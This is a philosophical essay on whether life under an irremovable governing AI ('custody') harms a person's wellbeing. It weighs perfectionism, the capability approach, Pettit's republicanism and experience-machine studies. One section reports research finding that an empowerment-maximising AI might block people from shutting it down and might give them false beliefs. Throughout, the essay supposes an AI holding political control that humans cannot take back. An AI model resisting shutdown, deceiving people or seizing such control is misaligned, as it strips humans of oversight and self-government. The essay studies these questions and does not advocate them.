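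Hurka thinks that success has some value on its own, and more when the person's competence helps to explain it. The pilot who lands the plane has therefore done something better than the pilot who passes the test. If Ines and her neighbours vote to advise the AI to dredge the harbour, and it does so because their reasons were good, they have also achieved something. If the AI had already decided to dredge, they reasoned well and got what they wanted, and each of those has some value. But their reasoning didn't cause the dredging, so it isn't an achievement in Hurka's sense.

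Parents can achieve a great deal by this standard. Suppose Ines's younger daughter is afraid of the water, and Ines must decide each day whether to encourage her or leave her alone. The decision involves only one child, but it may affect her for years. Open custody leaves such decisions to Ines. In managed custody the AI may choose the town and the school, but Ines still has to work out what to say to a frightened child at bedtime. If practical reason needs success, open custody is a moderate loss, because it removes the ends with the greatest extent but leaves many others, and managed custody is a much larger loss.

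Perfectionists still have to explain why success is a fuller *use* of reason and not just a welcome result. Gwen Bradford and the philosopher George Sher answer that some capacities have goals built into them. For example, the goal of theoretical reason is truth, so a person who reaches the truth uses it more successfully than one who doesn't. Von Kriegstein replies that even if a capacity has a goal, reaching that goal may not affect how well someone used the capacity. The rejected candidate was also aiming at a place, and may have used practical reason as well as someone who got one.

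Final responsibility is the strictest standard. Dorsey discusses a milder idea from the philosophers T. H. Green and David Brink, who think responsible agency is what matters about our nature. A responsible agent can step back from her desires, ask which of them should guide her, and act on the answer. Ines can do all of this in her private life in open custody, but in managed custody she can't act on her answers about where to live or whom to marry. Her position there resembles that of the person Aristotle notoriously called a natural slave. *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) explains that, on Aristotle's view, an outside authority should set such a person's ultimate goals. It would be different if Ines had asked the AI for guidance. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that people authorise to help them pursue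 their own higher goals from goals that someone else imposes on them.

A perfectionist who finds open custody seriously bad for Ines on grounds of responsibility has to claim that she can't fully use practical reason if anyone can overrule her. That is too strict, because a trial judge uses practical reason fully even though a higher court can reverse her decisions. Likewise, Ines doesn't reason any less well about her daughter because the AI could take the decision away from her. A more plausible claim is that human beings together must have the last word, as they do when they can change the laws that the higher court applies. They don't have it under any version of custody. But humanity suffers this loss as a group, and Ines's share of it is small for the same reason that her vote had little influence.

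### Why human nature should decide what is good for someone

A critic can accept all this about reason and still doubt that using it well is what benefits a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, in discussing Aristotle, that a good example of a human being might not do what is best for herself, which could be to pursue pleasure or honour.

Bradford's main argument for perfectionism is that it gives a single explanation of the many things that seem good for people. Von Kriegstein doubts that this supports the theory. Humans characteristically light fires and have sex in every season, as Bernard Williams observed, so perfectionists need an account of human nature that leaves such things out. If they choose the account because it produces a sensible list of goods, they can't then use that list as evidence for the theory. Von Kriegstein also asks what we would say if discriminating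 against outsiders turned out to be a central human capacity. He suspects that few people would conclude that such discrimination was good for them. Similarly, if obeying a powerful leader turned out to be as central to human nature as reasoning, perfectionism might imply that living under the AI's rule was good for people.

Dorsey thinks it is arbitrary to give a person's species so much importance. He imagines that the Neanderthals survived, now live in our societies, and are as intelligent as we are. Traditional perfectionism implies that what is good for a Neanderthal is fundamentally different from what is good for her human friend, which he finds absurd. Green and Brink avoid this result because both friends are responsible agents. But Dorsey thinks that being a responsible agent has more to do with morality and rational action than with what is good for the agent.

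Dorsey's own solution is to replace human nature with a person's nature as a valuer. Someone flourishes as a valuer if the things she values for her own sake fit together, are appropriate to value, and come about. This is close to Raibley's theory, except that Dorsey doesn't require people to bring about what they value through their own actions. If he wants to hear a Beethoven symphony and doesn't mind how, he does equally well by going to a concert or by letting his spouse put the record on. Similarly, someone who wants better fishing laws for her own sake, and doesn't mind who makes them, loses nothing if the AI does. Renata does mind who makes them, so open custody still harms her.

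### Whether pleasure gets its due

Dorsey also borrows a scene from P. G. Wodehouse's *Right Ho, Jeeves*, in which Bertie Wooster spends a restful afternoon throwing cards into a top hat. The afternoon seems good for Bertie, though it uses hardly any of the capacities that perfectionists care about. Many comforts of custody are like this, so a theory that ignored them would make Ines's life look worse than it is.

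Bradford replies that seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is itself fundamental to human nature. Bertie therefore uses one of his central capacities successfully when he enjoys himself, and a person in pain is failing to use it. Dorsey objects that the same reasoning would apply to having sex without regard to season, which is just as characteristic of humans. Someone who wanted sex only in winter would then be failing to use a human capacity, and her life would be worse for it. Fletcher (2022), in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, argues that Bradford's theory improves on earlier ones but still can't explain why every pain that is bad for people is bad. Custody raises a further difficulty, because if pleasure is good as a success in seeking pleasure, it is unclear why Ines should benefit from pleasures that the AI supplies without her seeking them.

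On Dorsey's theory, the afternoon is good for Bertie simply because he values it. Hurka, according to von Kriegstein, instead gave up pure perfectionism and now counts pleasure as a separate good alongside knowledge and achievement. Ines has the same comforts in open custody as in the free future, so counting her pleasure doesn't change the size of the gap between the two, but it makes the gap a smaller share of her wellbeing. Suppose that using her reason is worth 8 units to her in the free future and 6 in open custody, and that her pleasures are worth 10 in both. For a pure perfectionist who gives pleasure no weight, open custody takes away a quarter of her wellbeing, while on Hurka's mixed view it takes away a ninth.

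## The capability approach: being provided for without being free

Perfectionists judge Ines by how well she uses her capacities. On the capability approach, it also matters what else she could have done. In his 1985 lectures, *The Standard of Living*, Sen imagines two people who are starving and equally undernourished. One is very poor and has nothing to eat. The other has chosen to fast for religious reasons, and only he could eat instead.

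In Sen's terms, the two have the same functioning but different capabilities. A person's overall capability is the set of combinations of functionings she could choose. Sen also suggests including the alternatives in the description of a functioning. Going without food when one could eat is then a different "refined functioning" from going without because there is none.

This lets the approach distinguish lives that look the same. Ines might have the same husband in managed custody as in open custody, but in managed custody she couldn't leave him. Her town might have exactly the same laws in open custody as in the free future, but in open custody she and her neighbours couldn't change them.

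Sen is cautious about how much lost options matter. If someone who can live in ways A, B, C or D chooses A, and the other three then become unavailable, he says only that it is "not absurd" to think her standard of living has fallen. He also thinks freedom depends on how good the options are, not just how many there are. Having only one option is better if it is the one the person would have picked from a longer list. So if the AI assigns Ines the husband she would have chosen anyway, she is less unfree, in Sen's sense, than if it assigns her someone else.

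### Where Ines's losses fall

In his 1984 lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen considers both a person's wellbeing and her agency, and thinks that neither can replace the other. Her wellbeing is how well her own life goes. Her agency concerns all the goals she has reason to pursue, including goals for other people or for the world. Each can be assessed by what she achieves or by what she is free to achieve. Someone who gives her life to win a great cause, for example, achieves a lot as an agent but not in wellbeing. The table applies these four categories to Ines in open custody.

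| | What she achieves | What she is free to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| **Wellbeing** | Health, a happy marriage, the choir and the boats | Many different private lives, but none in which she helps to govern |
| **Agency** | Her goals for her family and friends, and those public goals that the AI happens to share | A great deal in private life, but nothing in public life that the AI opposes |

Her achieved wellbeing is nearly the same as in the free future. Her largest loss is in what she is free to achieve as an agent. In the free future she would have little influence alone, but she could join a movement that had some chance of changing the law.

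Custody could therefore be very bad for Ines as an agent but only slightly bad for her wellbeing. To count it as a serious loss of wellbeing, a capability theorist has to say that being free to live differently is part of living well. In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) finds two reasons for this in Sen's work: freedom adds to wellbeing in its own right, and the other things that make up wellbeing are better when people achieve them freely. The second reason has little force in open custody, because Ines chose her husband and her boats, but in managed custody it implies that nearly everything she has is worth less.

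### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Sen declined to draw up a fixed list of the capabilities that matter. Martha Nussbaum lists ten and thinks every government should secure all of them for everyone. The table shows how each fares. Nussbaum divides the tenth into political and material parts, so the table lists those separately.

| Capability | Open | Managed | Concealed | Reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
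| Life of normal length | Intact | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Bodily health | Intact | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Bodily integrity, including free movement | Intact | Lost | Intact | In doubt |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Intact | Intact | Weakened | Intact |
| Emotions and attachments | Intact | Weakened | Intact | Intact |
| Practical reason | Mostly intact | Mostly lost | Mostly intact | Weakened |
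| Affiliation, including equal dignity | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt |
| Living with other species | Intact | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Play | Intact | Weakened | Intact | Intact |
| Control over one's environment: political | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Control over one's environment: material | Weakened | Lost | Weakened | Weakened |

Custody fails most clearly on control over one's environment. The political half of this capability is being able to take part effectively in the decisions that govern one's life, which no version of custody allows. The material half includes holding property. Under open custody, Ines has a house, but the AI decides how people may use land, and no court could protect her house from the AI.

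Practical reason is the next clearest failure. Nussbaum defines it as the ability to form one's own idea of a good life and plan by it. Ines can do this in open custody, at least for her private life. In managed custody she can form the idea but hardly act on it, and in reshaped custody the AI has changed part of the idea.

Nussbaum wants governments to secure these capabilities and leave people free not to use them. Someone who never votes can still have political control, because she could vote. Ines's granddaughter Pilar has never wanted a say, but she lacks this central capability just as much as her angriest neighbour does. The approach therefore counts a capability as missing even when people's wants have shrunk to fit what is available.

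The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns describes an exception for small children and others who can't make well-reflected and responsible choices. With them, we often have to look directly at functionings, such as whether they are eating well. The exception depends on whether a person can choose responsibly, not on whether somebody else could choose better, so it wouldn't justify an AI managing Ines's life on the grounds that all humans are like children compared with it.

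Nussbaum also sets a threshold for each capability, and more of one can't make up for too little of another. Suppose the threshold is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. In open custody, Ines scores 9 on nine of the ten capabilities and 2 on control over her environment, for an average of 8.3. A woman in a poor but well-run democracy scores exactly 4 on all ten. Only the democracy meets Nussbaum's requirement, but it would be strange to conclude that the woman there has the better life. The threshold is more plausible as a test of whether a society treats people justly than as a measure of how well their lives go.

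According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, the philosopher Alison Jaggar criticises Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power. Custody is a good example, because political control is only part of one of the ten capabilities on Nussbaum's list, but whoever has it can take away the other nine.

### Whether freedom means holding the levers

Sen doesn't think people have to control something themselves to be free. Pettit cites two of Sen's examples. If doctors withhold a treatment because they know an unconscious patient would refuse it, they respect her liberty even though she isn't choosing anything. Police who prevent street crime serve the liberty of people who don't want to be mugged, although the police have the control. By this reasoning, an AI could make people freer by giving them what they would have chosen.

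The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Sen still gave freedom too much weight. He accused Sen of holding an "athletic" picture of wellbeing, in which people do well only through their own efforts. Olsaretti (2005) presents the objection as a dilemma: either Sen defines freedom too broadly, or his view implausibly requires people to be active to do well. Cohen thought that access to good things is what matters, and that a person has access to anything she actually has. On his view, Ines's good health counts in full, whoever provides it and for whatever reason.

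Pettit replies that people can be free without being active, but only if they get things *because* they prefer them. This has to hold whatever they prefer. Otherwise a prisoner could free himself by coming to want to stay in prison, and the AI could free Ines by removing her wish to govern herself.

Pettit adds that a person isn't free if her preferences count only as a favour from someone more powerful. This condition is in line with his view of domination, and he thinks Sen's reasoning supports it, although Sen doesn't state it. Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. They get plenty of food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and flights to the best hospitals abroad, and he doesn't mind if they decline any of it. Pettit agrees that they are much better off than before. But he thinks they have only good *prospects*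 of functioning well, not the capability to do so, because nothing obliges the ruler to continue. The same is true of Ines's private choices in open custody.

The argument from favour is more useful against custody than the claim that people should be free to neglect themselves, because it doesn't depend on the value of bad options. Pettit expects critics to call the option of going hungry or homeless a luxury if protecting it means that more people end up hungry or homeless. An AI that managed Ines's life well could make the same point about her option of marrying badly.

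It also suggests that Ines loses more than one vote among billions. Pettit says a democratic government may have to respect people's preferences even if they do nothing. The government may fear how they would react, activists may press their case for them, or the people in government may have to live under their own laws. In the free future, these pressures would give Ines some protection even if she never voted. Under custody, the AI has no reason to fear how people would react, no activist can force it to listen, and it doesn't live under the laws it makes.

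However, custody lacks two of the things that make the ruler's generosity troubling. His favour is fragile, while the AI's provision never lapses. His subjects might also have to flatter him and his family to keep their benefits, which Pettit expects most people to find repellent, whereas Ines can say in public that she hates the arrangement without any consequences. So if dependence on the AI makes her life worse, it must be for some reason other than insecurity or servility.

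### The kind master

Pettit's concern is partly historical. He argues that when Jeremy Bentham and William Paley wanted the state to take account of the freedom of women and servants as well as propertied men, they settled for a weaker ideal, on which people are free if nobody interferes with them. A wife or servant with a kind master could then count as free, and reformers didn't have to change the laws that gave him power. This is a strong objection to those laws, but it is harder to say whether a kind husband's unused power made his wife's life worse.

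Suppose Clara is a weaver owned by a master who has never interfered with her and never will. Dora is a free weaver with the same income, friends and pleasures. If Clara also had ten more years of healthy life than Dora, many people would think she was better off than Dora, but nobody should think it was any less unjust for her master to own her. So the injustice can't simply be that Clara is worse off.

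Clara might still lose some wellbeing by having a master. To see what the loss would be, suppose instead that she is free, but her town depends on a spring that could dry up, although it never will. She has no more control over the spring than she had over her master, yet few people would say that depending on it makes her life worse. So if having a master does make her life worse, the reason must be her relationship to another agent who stands above her. How people stand towards one another is usually a question of justice, but it could also matter for wellbeing. Many philosophers think that friendship, which is also a relationship, is good for people in itself, and being someone's equal could be good in the same way.

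Nussbaum's list can accommodate this idea because affiliation includes being treated as equal in worth to others. In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash argues that the capability approach and Pettit's view converge once self-respect and dignity are on the list. But Clara's loss of dignity may be worse than Ines's. Sen takes from Adam Smith the example of being able to appear in public without shame, which depends on what one's neighbours have. Clara lives among free people who may look down on her, while all of Ines's neighbours are as powerless as she is.

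The example of the kind master therefore gives us firm grounds for saying that custody is unjust, and weaker grounds for saying that it makes Ines's life go worse. In *A Question for Sen about Democracy and Justice*, Pettit also separates the two questions for whole regimes. He thinks that social and economic justice can outweigh democracy when we compare regimes, but that a theory of justice still shouldn't recommend undemocratic rule. He could consistently prefer open custody to a democracy in which many people starve, and still recommend neither.

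### What the approach can say about wellbeing

Sen says the capability approach defines a class of ways to value lives without singling one out. He doesn't offer it as a full theory of wellbeing. In *The Capability Approach*, Robeyns and Byskov (2025) attribute two claims to it: that the freedom to achieve wellbeing is of primary moral importance, and that we should understand wellbeing in terms of functionings and capabilities. Neither claim settles how much each capability is worth to the person who has it. Begon (2016) argues that people can use capabilities to measure justice without committing to a complete account of wellbeing.

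The approach still supports some comparisons. Sen points out that if one life is better than another in some respect and worse in none, it ranks higher whatever weights we use. The free future has the same comforts as open custody, so if a say in the laws has any value for Ines, the free future is better for her, though this comparison doesn't show how much better.

Other comparisons need weights, but not exact ones. Managed custody takes away Ines's private choices, while concealed custody hides who governs. If people agree that private choice matters between two and five times as much as knowing who governs, concealed custody ranks higher. Sen allows these weights to come from the person herself or from standards her society shares. Reshaped Ines might give self-government no weight, but her society could still give it some, unless the AI had reshaped everyone.

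### Writing human capability into an AI's objective

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI that tries to increase people's power to reach their goals. Earlier researchers had measured "empowerment" by how much a person's actions can influence the state of the world, in the technical sense of how much information passes from one to the other. Heitzig and Potham, inspired by Sen, instead measure how many possible goals each person could attain, and how reliably. In the version they find most natural:

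power of one person = log₂ (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + *C*₃² + …)

Each *C* is the probability that Ines would attain a particular goal if she had that goal, reduced if attaining it would take a long time. If she could attain any of four goals for certain and without delay, her power would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If her chance of attaining each were a half, it would be log₂ (4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

The AI then combines everyone's power in a way that favours the least powerful. With the parameter for inequality set to 1, the formula is:

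power of a group = −log₂ (2^(−*I*₁) + 2^(−*I*₂) + …)

Here *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the powers of individual people. Two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1. If one drops to 0 bits, the score falls below 0, however much power the other gains.

An AI with this objective would have a strong reason to avoid managed custody, because assigning people's homes, jobs and partners prevents them from achieving many possible goals. Unlike an AI that maximised satisfied desires, it would also gain nothing directly by removing Ines's wish to govern herself, since it counts the goals she might have, regardless of which ones she actually has.

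The objective protects self-government much less well. Suppose two of Ines's possible goals are for humans to settle Mars and for them to stay away. In the free future, her vote barely affects the result, so each goal might have a probability of about a half, and together they add ¼ + ¼ = ½ to the sum inside her logarithm. If the AI has already decided on settlement, one goal is certain and the other impossible, so they add 1 + 0 = 1. Losing her vote has raised her measured power. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could also measure the power of groups. This would register the collective loss, because voters acting together could bring about either result, which would add 2 to the group's sum in the free future but only 1 under custody.

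Heitzig and Potham also use simple models to work out how such an AI would behave. It would usually let people pause it but would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose the power it gives them. The more their power depended on its help, the less likely it would be to let them pause it. In a world like Ines's, where people depend on the AI for almost everything, an AI designed to empower them might therefore refuse to let them switch it off even briefly. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate, although Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty to discourage this. They haven't yet tested the objective in large environments with real people.

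Laukkonen and colleagues want people to keep authority over the AI's goals as well as over their own options. They propose that individuals and communities decide what their AI systems should aim at, with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. Some people might choose an AI that simply follows instructions, and others one that encourages their long-term development. This would prevent custody only if those communities could also replace an AI that ignored them.

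## What judgements about the experience machine show

Hedonists disagree with most of their rivals about whether a loss Ines never feels can make her life worse. The best-known argument that it can is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine.

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate someone's brain so that she would feel she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. She could choose her experiences from a large library, and once inside she wouldn't know they were artificial. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need her outside. In the 1974 version she comes out every two years to choose again, but in a version from 1989 she can choose a whole life at once.

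Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the machine, and gave three reasons. They want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years isn't brave, kind or witty. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans could build.

People can want things that do them no good, so their preference for reality doesn't prove that reality benefits them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. The proposed explanation is that so many people prefer reality because contact with it is good for them in itself. If that is right, hedonism is false. The argument fails if something else explains the preference better.

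### How many people refuse, and why

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 description to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter description, and 71% of their participants refused the machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When they replaced the machine with a pill, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%.

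This doesn't necessarily show that people object to tanks and electrodes more than to losing reality, because the pill makes people feel good without changing what they perceive. Those who take it still live in the real world, but they give up feelings that suit their circumstances.

Many of the students who refused the machine gave reasons that Nozick had ruled out. About a third of them showed imaginative resistance, meaning they didn't accept part of the story. For example, some people worry that the machine will break down, although it works perfectly in the story. Another 10% showed signs of an overactive imagination, adding features that the story didn't contain. Weijers counted students who found the machine scary or unnatural among this 10%. A reasonable objection, made in the encyclopedia, is that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

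Guido Löhr gave philosophers and lay people several versions of the thought experiment to test whether philosophers follow its rules better. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the lay people showed one of these two failures. One philosopher, for example, objected that a girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions, so their training gives little reason to trust their judgements about the machine over anyone else's.

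### Status quo bias

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) illustrates it with an experiment in which researchers rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar. About half the students should have received the gift they liked less, but only about 10% swapped when they had the chance.

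Nozick asks people to give up the life they already have, so the same bias could explain their refusals. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had 24 students, so the 54% and 50% results differ by one student. The 13% figure, which is sometimes quoted as the result of the whole study, mainly reflects people's aversion to prison.

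In another version, De Brigard stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life the students knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith asked a similar question of a more varied group in two countries, and 71% chose to stay. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion count against Nozick's reading of the refusals.

Smith suggested another explanation, that people who unplug lose everyone they know. Wanting to keep one's friends isn't irrational. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested how much relationships matter by offering 140 American adults a permanent place in a machine. Of these, 42% said accepting would be best for them. Another 101 people read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and were out of reach. In this group, 68% said they should accept. Other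 people seem to have been much of what participants valued in reality.

Weijers had also tried to remove the distortions one at a time. Rewording the story to leave out irrelevant factors raised acceptance by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger should do added 12, and saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine added another 12. Together, these changes raised acceptance from 16% to about 55%. Weijers concluded that the least biased version provides no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

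### Defending the preference for reality

Rowland (2017) replies in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that life in Weijers's machine was still far more enjoyable than life outside. Someone could think that reality is good for people and still choose the machine because so much extra pleasure outweighs that good. Stevenson (2018) similarly argues in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that people's answers are calculations about trade-offs rather than direct judgements about what is valuable.

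Rowland therefore made the two lives equally pleasant. Eighty-one people read about Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with half of his best experiences in each. He now had to choose one for the rest of his life, and would be equally happy and live equally long in either. Seventy-three people said that the real life would be best for him. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

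The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a serious mistake that participants had no option to say the two lives were equally good. Rowland anticipated this objection, arguing that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and noting that only one of the seventy-three wrote that it made no difference which life Boris chose.

A harder objection is the "freebie problem", which *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems* (2018) raises against a similar comparison of lives by the philosopher Eden Lin. If reality costs nothing, it makes sense to choose it just in case it matters. Geist (2024), in *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, sets this out as a sum. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that only experiences matter. She values the experiences in each life at 100, and thinks reality would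 add 20 if it mattered. Her expected values are then:

machine life = 100

real life = 100 + (0.05 × 20) = 101

Someone who is almost convinced of hedonism could still choose the real life for Boris, in case reality matters in itself. Rowland's result could therefore show only that few people are certain it doesn't. However, most participants wrote that reality does matter in itself, so they were probably not just hedging.

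Rowland's and Weijers's results are compatible. Most people seem to think that contact with reality matters to some extent, but about half of Weijers's students thought the stranger should give it up for a much more enjoyable life. These results are a problem for hedonism, though a smaller one than philosophers once thought.

### Whether the machine also troubles desire theories

Desire theorists usually think the machine supports their view. Most people want real friends and real achievements, and the machine supplies only the appearance of them. In *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, Lowe and Stenberg (2017) argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theories.

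The first objection to desire theories closely resembles the one against hedonism. Suppose, for example, that Viktor wants only a lifetime of pleasant experiences and doesn't care whether any of them are real. In the experience machine he gets everything he wants, so a desire theory implies that his life there is excellent. Anyone who rejects hedonism because life in the machine seems poor should find this conclusion just as hard to accept.

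In their second objection, Lowe and Stenberg ask whether someone who accepts a desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in. Ines wants her real daughters and her real choir, so the machine would frustrate her current desires. But if she could first replace those desires with a passion for the machine's experiences, it could satisfy her completely. A theory that judges each possible life by the desires she would have in it seems to imply that she should make the change. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also doubts that desire theories escape the problem.

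In reshaped custody, the AI makes a smaller change of this kind to Ines without asking her. Desire theorists can give the same replies in both cases. They can count the desires Ines would lose, for example, or give no credit for satisfying new desires that were created in order to be satisfied. If they instead accept that reshaped Ines is doing well, they will find it hard to deny that someone who comes to love the tank could be doing well too.

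### What carries over to custody

Unlike the experience machine, open custody leaves people in contact with reality. Ines has real daughters and real boats, and she knows who governs her, but she has lost control. Someone could refuse the machine without hesitation and still think that open custody does Ines no harm, so the 84% who refused the machine can't all be counted as opponents of custody.

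The film *The Matrix* makes it easy to confuse the two losses. Its machines have defeated humanity in a war and enslaved people inside a simulated world. Viewers who would rather escape may object to the illusion, the captivity or both, and we can't tell which from their reaction. By contrast, friendly and trustworthy beings provide the 1989 experience machine. But the film may still influence answers in some studies. In one of Weijers's reversed stories, a stranger offers the reader a red pill and a blue pill, as in the film but with the colours swapped.

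Nozick's machine doesn't isolate reality perfectly either, because people inside it would probably make no choices, and certainly no free ones, as he added in 1989. He had earlier imagined a "result machine" that produces in the real world whatever a person would have brought about herself. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about such machines. An AI that passed exactly the laws that Ines and her neighbours would have chosen would be a result machine for politics. Nozick's worry applies more obviously to managed custody, where the AI also settles Ines's home, work and marriage.

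Concealed custody is closer to the experience machine, though Ines's false belief is about only one part of her life. Nozick also gives an example much like that of the businessman who dies happy without learning that his family deceived him. He thinks few of us would want such a life for our children, however happy it felt. Even Weijers, who rejects the argument from the machine, thinks the businessman's case may avoid status quo bias. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer worry that when we compare real and illusory lives, we may prefer the real one partly because it does other people some good, which is a moral reason and not a fact about wellbeing.

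Nozick also considers a machine that gives everyone the same illusion, and finds this less objectionable than a private illusion. Everyone in Ines's town shares the false belief that humans govern, so by this reasoning concealed custody is less bad for her than it would be if she alone were deceived.

The table matches the main findings to the versions of custody they bear on.

| Finding | Closest version | Important difference |
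|---|---|---|
| Most people refuse the original machine | Concealed | Ines is deceived about government, not about everything |
| About half choose to stay in a machine they have always lived in | Concealed | Learning the truth would not cost Ines her friends |
| Most people prefer a real life that is equally pleasant | Concealed | The choice says little about how much reality is worth |
| More people accept a pill than a machine | Reshaped | They choose the pill, and it changes feelings, not desires |
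| More people accept the machine if their family is already out of reach | Managed | The AI might move Ines away from her family but not out of reach |

None of these findings tests open custody. The closest to a test is a change in Weijers's wording. In 2011, students read that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 75 of 124 (60%) said that the stranger should connect. In 2012, Weijers changed the wording so that the decisions only *felt* autonomous, and about 55% said that the stranger should connect. Such a drop would be expected if people value making real choices, but different students answered each year, and a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The choices were also personal, such as which goals to strive for, and open custody leaves those choices to Ines.

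Status quo bias can also distort judgements about custody itself. People who live under human government may exaggerate what they would lose, and people like Pilar, who grew up under the AI, may not see what they are missing.

### A study that would vary control alone

Rowland's design could be adapted to isolate control. Participants would read about a stranger who has spent half his life in each of two towns and must now settle in one. The towns have equally capable AIs, the same comforts and the same laws, which are the ones their residents want. He would be just as happy in either town, live just as long and have equally good friends. Residents of the first town can overrule or replace the AI, though they have never needed to, while residents of the second can't and never will be able to.

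Everyone in the first version of the story knows who is in charge. Other participants would read versions in which the residents are wrong about it, which gives four towns:

| | Residents know who is in charge | Residents are wrong about it |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans can replace the AI** | Free future | People govern but think the AI does |
| **Humans cannot replace the AI** | Open custody | Concealed custody |

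Comparing the rows would show how much people think control matters, and comparing the columns would show how much they think the truth matters. Residents of the unfamiliar town at the top right have control without knowing it. If people think life there is no better than life in concealed custody, they may value control only when the person who has it knows it.

Participants should be able to answer "equally good" or "don't know" when comparing two lives, since Stevenson found that the main earlier studies offered only two choices. They should also say separately whether each arrangement is just. If they called the second town unjust but thought the stranger would do equally well there, that would suggest people see custody as a wrong rather than a loss of wellbeing.

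To avoid the freebie problem, the study must make participants weigh control against something else of value. The researchers could ask how many extra years of healthy life would make the second town as good for the stranger as the first. If a typical answer was two years on top of eighty, people would be treating control as a real but small part of wellbeing. Finally, the researchers could tell half the participants that humans have always governed both towns until now, and tell the other half that an AI has. A large difference between the two groups' answers would be a sign of status quo bias.

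Even a well-designed study would measure only what people believe about wellbeing. A hedonist could accept every result and still argue that people are mistaken, perhaps because control has nearly always been useful and they find it hard to imagine a world where it isn't.

### What philosophers think

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked academic philosophers whether they would enter the experience machine. Among those who answered, 76.9% said they would not, 13.3% said they would, and 9.7% gave some other answer. These figures are similar to those for students. The survey results don't show how many philosophers think the machine would be bad for them, because someone could refuse for the sake of her children while believing she would be better off inside.

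About 970 philosophers also answered a question about theories of wellbeing:

| Theory | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Objective list | 53.2% |
| Desire satisfaction | 18.6% |
| Hedonism or experientialism | 12.7% |
| Other | 20.1% |

The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because philosophers could choose more than one answer. Perfectionism, value fulfilment and the capability approach were not among the options. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and many of those did not answer this question, so the percentages may not represent the profession exactly.

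The survey is good evidence that hedonism is a minority view among philosophers and that many informed people take unfelt losses seriously. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because many of them learned about wellbeing from textbooks that presented the experience machine as a decisive objection to hedonism. Their agreement therefore counts for less than the same number of independent judgements would.

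The survey also does not show how philosophers would judge Ines's life, because those who accept an objective list theory disagree about whether autonomy belongs on the list.

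## Whether a comfortable powerless life is still worth living

Ines could be much worse off under custody than in the free future and still have a good life. Her life is worth living if it is above the neutral level, where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Losing good things brings a life down towards that level, but only something bad can take it below. So it matters whether having no say is merely the absence of something good or is bad in itself.

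Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, illustrates the difference between lacking a good and suffering a bad with someone who sets out to buy an ice cream but has to stop because of excruciating back pain. Missing the ice cream only deprives him of a pleasure, while the pain makes his life worse. Philosophers call the study of such positive bads the theory of ill-being. Kagan (2014), in *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, argues that a theory of what is good for people doesn't settle what is bad for them. For hedonists the obvious bad is pain, so custody is positively bad only to the extent that it is painful. Other theorists have to work out the opposites of their goods.

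### The opposites of knowledge and achievement

False belief is a better candidate than ignorance for the opposite of knowledge. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, points out that even the most learned person is ignorant of infinitely many truths, so if all ignorance were bad, everyone's life might be infinitely bad. According to Kauppinen (2022), in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, Kagan thinks false beliefs are bad for people, and worse if also unjustified. Thomas Hurka thinks a false belief is no worse than having no belief, unless the person ignored the norms of reason in forming it. Rice gives false beliefs no negative weight.

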